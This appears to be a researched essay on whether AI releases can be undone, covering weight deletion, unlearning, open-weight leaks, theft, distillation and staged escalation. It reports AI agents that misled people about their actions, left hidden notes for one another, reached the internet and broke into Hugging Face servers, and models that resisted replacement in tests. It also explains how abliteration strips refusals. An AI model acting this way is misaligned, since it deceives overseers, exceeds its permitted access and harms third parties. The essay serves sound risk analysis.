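A developer avoids much of this trouble by not releasing the model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes two problems found in internal testing, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model sometimes misled people about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without checking, even using outside tools and services when that could be risky.

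OpenAI reportedly hopes to build future models on the same base model, meaning the weights before the later rounds of training. Whether that is sensible depends on where the problems came from, which the company was still investigating. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that much of a model's behaviour takes shape in later training, which favours reusing the base. If some of the problems came from the base, models built on it may inherit them.

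### Deleting the weights or preserving them

Deletion is the most complete form of withdrawal, provided that the developer finds every copy. After the July incident, OpenAI chose to lock up the weights of the models involved. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models, but on 29 July staff found another checkpoint from that family still in light use. Even a developer that has never lost a file may not know where all its copies are. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. Destroying a key makes every file that depends on it unreadable, including forgotten copies, but it doesn't affect copies stored unencrypted.

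The main safety argument for deletion is that nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. Anthropic accepted this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. The policy said "we will delete model weights" if a model became dangerously capable and the company could not secure it properly, even with stopgap measures. The company expected to need this rarely.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users value a particular model and researchers want to study old ones. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when faced with replacement, and Anthropic hoped the promise would give future models less reason to. It also thought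 that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though it was very unsure about this.

The two commitments could conflict if Anthropic found that it could not protect a model it had already released. It has since allowed exceptions to preservation in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. Preservation ordinarily seems the better policy, because a developer can delete a stored model later but can't recover a deleted one. Stored weights also let a developer investigate a model's behavior. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany its models in ChatGPT. It could hardly learn such things about a model it had erased. However, the weights can be stolen for as long as they are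 stored, so the policy depends on secure storage.

### Removing a single ability

Deleting a model to remove one dangerous ability also discards everything else it can do. Unlearning is an attempt to remove only that ability. The simplest method runs ordinary training in reverse on text about the forbidden subject, shifting the weights to increase the model's error, while training normally on other text to protect its remaining abilities. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal calculations whenever it processes text on that subject.

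This can work well, judging by the model's answers. Li and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* and tested it on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. A model with seven billion weights answered about 64 per cent of them correctly before RMU and about 31 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

Such a score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the others. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the weights no longer contained the remaining facts, the retraining should not have helped. When the facts came from the model's original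 training, it recovered 88 per cent of its pre-unlearning accuracy on those it had not been retrained on.

Very little retraining may be needed to restore abilities that unlearning removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) trained on just ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had supposedly removed.

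Outsiders can't retrain a model whose weights they don't have, so shallow unlearning is more useful while the developer holds every copy. It can then act as an extra safeguard against ordinary users. But the developer retrains its models all the time. If ten unrelated examples can bring an ability back, a routine update might do so by accident, and the developer would have to test for the ability again after every update.

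Methods that remove knowledge more thoroughly lose much of the saving in computing over training from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The strongest version of this method produced a model that resisted retraining about as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted material, but it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as training from scratch. Those results came from small models doing simple language and arithmetic tasks.

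Another option is to leave the material out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the request. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those. For now, though, a developer that wants to be sure an ability is gone should probably expect to repeat much of the training.

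### Effects outside the file

These measures act on a model or on access to it, but they do little about what the model did while running. In July 2026, models had serious effects outside OpenAI before any release.

The tests measured how well the models could break into computer systems. OpenAI ran them in supposedly isolated environments, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. In May, during earlier training runs, agents that were meant to work alone had begun leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in one of the tests, and they advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the service. Engineers took it offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the notes.

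Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave notes and another route to the internet. The engineers had cleaned up the service, but the model they were still running had been trained while the first set of notes was there, and its weights still contained whatever it had learned from them.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with their test problems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert from OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and the next day the company connected it to Hugging Face's disclosure.

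OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It improved that monitoring using what it learned from its investigation, so the estimate may be generous. METR (2026) and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to form an independent view of the models' behaviour, and they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account for much of the rest.

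The two companies could repair part of the damage. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and started rebuilding the affected systems, and Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. But nobody could undo the exposure of the private material, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, had copied a little of it into a public dataset. On 19 July a different model found material left over from the earlier activity in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

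Effects can also escape through a mistake in setting up a test. In a report on tests by outside companies, OpenAI describes an exercise with a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. The testers had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real site.

A model's writing also remains in circulation after the model is withdrawn. People publish what models write, and developers train later models on published text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an early version that repeated details from a fictional scenario the company had used in an experiment. Transcripts of the experiment were online and had ended up in the training data. Developers can filter out such material once they recognise it, but some traits may pass to new models in a form no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud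 et al., 2025), a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. This happened only when both had the same base model, so a developer that builds new models on an old base has more reason than others to be careful with the old model's outputs.

Users adapt to a model too. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. So many people objected, some of them emotionally attached to the old one, that OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back within days. Businesses can also come to depend on a model by building products around it. During the Fable 5 suspension they could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. If a developer has retired all its older models, switching off the newest one will be much more disruptive.

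Finally, a developer that deletes a model still knows how to make it. It has the training code, the data and a record of what failed, so it could probably build a replacement for less than the first model cost. Its employees can take part of that knowledge to a competitor. Other developers may also build similar models independently. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

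## How a trained model passes beyond recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control every copy. The same can happen if someone leaks or steals the weights. Competitors can also reproduce many of the model's abilities without the weights, by training their own model on its answers or by working out how to build something similar.

### Open release and leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let people download the files from one another through BitTorrent, without a central server. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not reach the people who already had one. A week after the leak, a programmer had one of the smaller versions running on a laptop.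 Meta had planned a modest step, extending access from its own staff to approved researchers, but the leak made the models available to everyone. LLaMA was weak by present standards, and nobody seems to have traced any major harm to the leak.

Many developers now publish weights deliberately. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, which studied the practice for the White House in 2024, notes that these developers cannot withdraw access or moderate how people use the model. A developer can ask a hosting site to remove the file, but anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, which has no central host that could remove the file.

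Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, and it can stop only the copies on its own servers. It can still refuse to publish the next model. It can also help repair damage, but with less information, because it no longer sees what users do. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests two partial remedies. Halting downloads slows the spread of a harmful model, and offering a safer replacement may lead people to abandon the old one sooner. Both probably work best on people who had no interest in the harmful ability.

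Even when a site removes a model, users can keep it available by uploading copies elsewhere. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Uploaders had a short time before the site took the models down. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save the models during this period and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

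People also alter the copies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and on a closed service they add filters that check requests and responses. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and remove the refusals. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and other researchers found that a single pattern in a model's internal activity could determine whether it refused a request. People have since built tools that suppress this pattern, a process they call abliteration.

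Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, found that in 2024 an abliterated version of a new open model took more than 24 days on average to appear online. The average is now under three days, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*. The non-profit also scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted requests for help with terrorism. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated version scored 3.

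WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of these altered models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July, and that many more remained. These figures count listings, and one original model can have many because people upload compressed and modified versions of it. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The person who made that version had labelled it "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same person stayed up, as did similar models by others.

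Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular abliteration tool, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and many people who want one surely mean no harm. The danger depends mostly on how capable the original model was, and models have been getting more capable. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the research organisation Epoch AI also found the model capable. Its *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about 1,000 dollars each.

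More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that policymakers should not prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that they conceded "real and distinct risks". But they held that open models make advanced AI more accessible, help people find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead.

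Others doubt that this favours defenders overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos argues that attackers move faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both camps have money at stake. But even Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the letter, acknowledge in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports.

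Users also want permanence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of open models that providers can't change or retire them. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5, but nobody could cut off a laboratory running an open model on its own machines. For most models this is a good argument for openness. But a developer has to weigh this benefit against the dangers before release, because it can't take the model back if the dangers turn out to be worse than it thought.

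### How quickly copies multiply

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A connection of 1 gigabit a second, which some homes have, can send it in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. A connection ten times faster needs about 13 minutes. People often run models at half a byte per weight to save memory, which halves these times at some cost in quality.

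If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten rounds, or 22 hours. BitTorrent can be faster because downloaders start sharing pieces before they have the whole file.

The chance of getting every copy deleted falls quickly as the number of holders grows. If each holder independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting the file when asked, the chance that all n holders do so is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 holders that is about 37 per cent, and for 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. These figures are too high, because the people who want a model for harmful purposes are the least likely to delete it.

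A copy does nothing until someone runs it on suitable chips. A one-terabyte model needs roughly the memory of a server with eight high-end chips, which typically costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most individuals can't afford such a server, but they can rent one or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network, a task it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt at this task with the open model GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at advertised prices, and one with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19.

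The need for chips therefore limits how many copies can run at once more than it limits who can run one. It also leaves governments some power to stop a model after its developer no longer can. Large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where NTIA observes that takedown requests are more likely to work. But this power weakens over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of leading models within a year or less.

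### Theft

A thief takes the same file that an open developer gives away, but is more likely to keep it private. That limits the number of people who can misuse the model, but the developer may not know that it can no longer withdraw it. Even if the developer found out and the police seized a copy, nobody could show that it was the only one.

In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for its customers. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that Fireworks later admitted the breach went further than it had first announced, and that the intruders had viewed some customers' unfinished model weights. The security company Wiz counts Fireworks among at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions that month.

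Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the think tank RAND, define five security levels by the kind of attack that a developer at each level could probably withstand:

1. attempts by amateurs
2. opportunistic attempts by professionals
3. attacks by criminal syndicates and by insiders
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
5. operations to which those agencies give top priority.

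They advise developers to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and guard against dishonest employees. They expected protection against the most capable states to need much more investment over several years.

Model weights are harder to steal because the file is large. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to get out, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic included such limits in the stricter ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025.

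Developers have claimed much less than the top level. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended security at roughly RAND's second level for several dangerous abilities, and at the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research. Recommending a level does not show that a company has reached it, and outsiders can check very little about developers' security.

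If these claims are accurate, a determined state could probably steal a leading developer's weights. Training a dangerous model and never releasing it is less risky than publishing it, but the developer still can't be certain that the step is reversible.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model without moving the original file. Engineers train the second model, called the student, on the outputs of the original, called the teacher. They originally used distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they still do.

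At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Engineers who can see the teacher's probabilities train the student to match them, by adjusting the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v).

The sum runs over every possible token v, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6, "nurse" 0.3 and "surgeon" 0.1, the student can learn from one example that all three words would fit and how well each would.

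A competitor usually gets only text. The engineers then adjust the student's weights to reduce −log q(y), where y is the one token the teacher produced. If the service picks tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, this loss averages out to the same L over many samples, but the competitor needs far more of them. To estimate the 0.1 for "surgeon" to within about 0.01, it would have to ask the teacher the same question around 900 times.

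Distillers look for answers that a model can learn more from, especially those with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

How much a student model learns from another model's answers depends heavily on how good it already is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but closer tests showed that they had mostly learned its style and had improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

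DeepSeek got better results with stronger student models and more reasoning for them to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. One student with 32 billion weights solved 73 per cent of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead.

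A student can therefore pick up skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate, but it does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or code. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* explains that a company must first build a fairly powerful model of its own, and then needs more money, computing power and talent to use the outputs. Anthropic considers the teacher's safeguards unlikely to carry over either, and a distiller has little reason to collect the teacher's refusals.

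### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

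In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported this in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. On 8 September, three US security agencies published a joint warning about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. By then, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories since February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

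Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity by more than 15,000 users and tied a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives this figure and also reports a later claim, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has published technical records that would verify that claim.

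The Indian Express reported in September that the accused companies had not responded publicly, although IBTimes UK says that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote China's commerce ministry as calling the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice that US companies use too. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

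It is hard to say how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure its contribution. The Indian Express quotes Charles O'Neill, a head of model training at the US company Baseten, as saying that people overstate the role of Anthropic's models. Baseten sells access to Chinese models, so he is not a neutral witness.

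DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples gives a rough sense of scale. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 16 times as many, which could have helped a great deal in the later rounds of training. It attributes 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number in the experiment, which seems too few to explain much of that company's success. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and some exchanges are far more useful for training than others.

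Attempts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic says that new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. If distillation explains most of the Chinese models' progress, they should fall further behind as such defences spread. The test won't be clean, though. The sources cited by IBTimes UK say the Chinese companies moved on to OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of other people's legitimate conversations.

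When someone distils a developer's model, the developer has no control over the resulting student model. It can switch off the teacher to stop further copying, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already saved. Several of the accused companies also publish weights, so an ability that one company offered only through a closed service can end up in a file that anyone can download.

### Others build the same thing

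Competitors would catch up to some extent even if no answers or files leaked. They read published research, hire one another's staff and learn from a leader's product what is possible.

Epoch AI measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first did as well as the best open model on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, about five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch AI's average lag for January to May 2026 was four months.

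AISI tested the hacking ability of open models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found a wider gap in 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar lag from a separate study by Lyptus Research.

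| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

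The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are limited. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

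Even if the lag is eight months, a leading developer that takes a step can expect others to take a similar one within a year, and some of them will publish the weights. This also makes refusal less effective, because a developer that declines to train a more capable model only delays it until somebody else trains one.

How long that takes depends partly on how much the followers rely on the leader. If they depend mainly on distillation, a leader that keeps its new model private will slow them down too. If they could do the work alone, its restraint gains a few months at most. Their reliance is probably somewhere in between, and differs from one company to another.

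Those months still have some value. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The same reasoning supports a common reply to worries about permanence, that an escaped model matters less as better ones appear, because defenders with newer models may be able to stop attackers who use it.

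This is true of some contests, if the defender acts in time. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users, who were still exposed to the flaws. Other dangers hardly depend on how the model compares with newer ones. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its instructions will work just as well after a better model comes out.

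### Recall in law

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The Act took the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law and defines them for AI systems, the products that people build with models. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is closer to withdrawing a step with a drug or a reactor, and covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the return or shutdown of a system that others already have. A carmaker can often trace the cars it has sold, and buyers can't copy them. The provider of a closed model could comply within hours, as Anthropic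 did with Fable 5. The provider of an open model could remove its own downloads and ask hosts and customers to do the same. That might satisfy the law, but private copies would remain.

The law offers little protection against distillation either. Some legal scholars think distillation could violate US trade secret law, but no US court has ruled on this, according to The Indian Express. A court could award damages and perhaps order a company to stop using its student model, but it could not recover the weights once the company had published them.

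NTIA concluded that any restriction on open weights will work best on models that developers have not yet widely released. But it recognized that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may appear only after release.

California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training the largest models. The final text covered training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers while others kept running the model. A clause that covered every copy would in effect have banned open release, because no developer that publishes its weights could comply.

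## Whether escalation in steps works without a way back

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its main remaining power is to refuse the next step. Drug trials and reactor start-ups rely on much more than that. How useful small steps remain for such a developer depends on which parts of the usual argument for them require steps to be reversible.

### The argument for small steps

People seldom spell out the case for staged escalation, but it goes roughly as follows:

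1. Each step gives information about what the next one would do.
2. If a step is dangerous, there are signs of this before the harm becomes grave.
3. People who see the signs can stop the exposure and withdraw what the step introduced.
4. The loss from any one step is therefore limited.

A permanent step contradicts the third premise outright, and it also weakens the first two.

When doctors in a cancer trial see two dose-limiting toxicities at the same dose, they can take those patients off the drug, and they don't give anyone a higher dose. If a developer publishes a model's weights and learns a month later that the model is very good at attacking hospital networks, it can hold back the next model and warn the hospitals, but the published model stays in use. Information from a permanent step can change only later steps, so if the developer had no further release planned, the information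 comes too late to affect any release.

The second premise has to be stricter for permanent steps. In a drug trial, signs can appear after the dose has crossed the threshold, as long as the doctors still have time to act, and the 3+3 design depends on this. After a permanent step, such a sign comes too late, so it has to appear at a lower level, while people can still refuse to go higher.

Escalating in steps no longer limits the loss once copies of a model are outside its developer's control. A drug trial limits the loss by limiting how many people take the drug and for how long. After a leak like LLaMA's, the loss depends on what every holder of a copy does for as long as copies exist. A reactor held at 50 per cent power stays there, but holders of a published model can retrain it and connect it to better tools, so it may become more capable after its developer has stopped working on it.

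### A threshold that gives no warning

Being able to refuse the next step can help very little on its own. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, shows this with a model of people who share a natural resource, such as a freshwater reservoir. If they draw the water down too far, salt water enters and ruins the reservoir permanently. They don't know how far is too far, only that past levels of use did no harm. By taking a little more, they learn whether the new level is safe, but not how close they are to the threshold. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which doesn't reveal the exact size at which it will burst.

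He assumes that the threshold is fixed and that crossing it is equally disastrous however far people overshoot. Under these assumptions, splitting an increase into several steps has no benefit.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 10, and people want to move from 2 to 6. If they go in one step, they cross the threshold with a probability of 4/8, or 1/2. If they go in four steps of one unit, they have a 7/8 chance of surviving the first. The threshold must then lie between 3 and 10, so their chance of surviving the second step is 6/7, and so on. Their chance of surviving all four is

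7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 1/2.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. Let L(x) be the probability that the threshold lies above x. Someone who is safe at s survives a step of size a with probability L(s + a)/L(s). If they then take another step of size b, their chance of surviving both is

L(s + a)/L(s) × L(s + a + b)/L(s + a) = L(s + a + b)/L(s),

which is the chance of surviving a single step of size a + b. The risk depends on where people end up, however they get there.

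In this example, each safe step makes the next one more dangerous. The chance of crossing the threshold rises from 1/8 on the first step to 1/5 on the fourth, although people who have survived three steps may well feel safer than when they started. They would have a better reason to feel safe if there might be no threshold at all. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of no threshold, and that otherwise it lies between 2 and 10 as before. Reaching 6 safely raises the chance of no threshold to 2/3, but the risk of the next one-unit step has still risen from 1/16 at the start to 1/12.

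Diekert concludes that people should experiment once or never, because small steps don't reduce the risk and people would rather have the benefits sooner. They should choose how far they are willing to go, which need not be far, and accept the whole risk of going there. In one of his examples, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and the benefit grows with the square root of use. If each year's benefits count for 95 per cent of the previous year's, then by his formula a single owner starting from zero should go straight to about 35 per cent of the maximum and stay there. An owner who is already at 35 per cent shouldn't move. People who already have more should gamble less, because a collapse would destroy what they have too.

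Staying longer at a safe level doesn't help locate the threshold in this kind of problem. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds random fluctuations to the level of the reserves. As long as the reserves stay above their lowest past level, the owner runs no immediate risk of crossing the threshold and learns nothing more about where it is. A developer in the same position could leave an open model in use for ten years without learning whether the next one would be safe.

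### What makes small steps useful again

Diekert's result depends on its assumptions, and small steps become useful again if the harm grows with the overshoot. If people in the earlier example go from 2 to 6 in one step and cross the threshold, they land on average 2 units beyond it. If they take four steps and stop once they notice they have crossed it, they land on average half a unit beyond. Their chance of crossing is still 1/2, but if the harm is proportional to the overshoot, the smaller steps reduce the expected harm by three quarters. Going slowly delays the benefits, so Diekert finds that several steps are best only if the harm rises steeply enough. He gives this as one reason why a climate model by Lemoine and Traeger favours a gradual approach.

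Small steps also help when signs of danger appear below the threshold. People who take small steps are more likely to reach a level where they can see the signs and refuse to go further, whereas one large step may take them past both the signs and the threshold. They don't need to undo any earlier step for this to work.

Being able to reverse a step changes the problem more, because people can then learn by crossing the threshold. They could try 6, then 4 or 8 depending on the result, and after three tests they would know the threshold to within one unit. Cancer trials work roughly this way. If crossing the threshold were permanent, the first test would have a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

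People can also learn between steps by doing research. Diekert leaves this out because he assumes they have already learned all they can from similar resources. Suppose instead that a research project can show whether the threshold is above or below level 6, and that people go to 6 only if it is above. The project might be possible from the start, or it might need something that exists only at level 4, such as a more capable model to study.

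| Plan | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance of reaching 6 safely |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to 6 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Go to 6 in four steps | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Go to 4, do the research, then decide | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Do the research at 2, then decide | 0 | 50 per cent |

In this example, a pause between steps has value only if somebody does research during it, and it is best to do that research before the first step if possible.

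The common belief that many small trials teach more than one big one fits problems in which every step can be reversed. Mathematicians study these as bandit problems, named after slot machines. A gambler learns the unknown odds of several machines by playing them. If a machine pays out about half the time, 100 plays give its odds to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 plays to within about 5. Each bad play costs one coin, and the gambler can always go back to another machine. In Diekert's reservoir, by contrast, people learn nothing from repeating a safe trial and can't repeat a disastrous one.

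Diekert notes that players in bandit problems often learn too slowly, because each would rather let the others do the experimenting. By contrast, users of the reservoir usually experiment too much, because each keeps the extra water but shares the risk with everyone else.

A closed AI service is a lot like a bandit problem, in which a gambler can try a new slot machine and then return to the old one. The developer can give a new version to 1 per cent of its users, compare the results and go back to the old version. It can't undo the publication of a model's weights, though a company that has worked this way for years might naturally treat publication as one more experiment.

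### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. They studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land, but the same reasoning applies to publishing a model.

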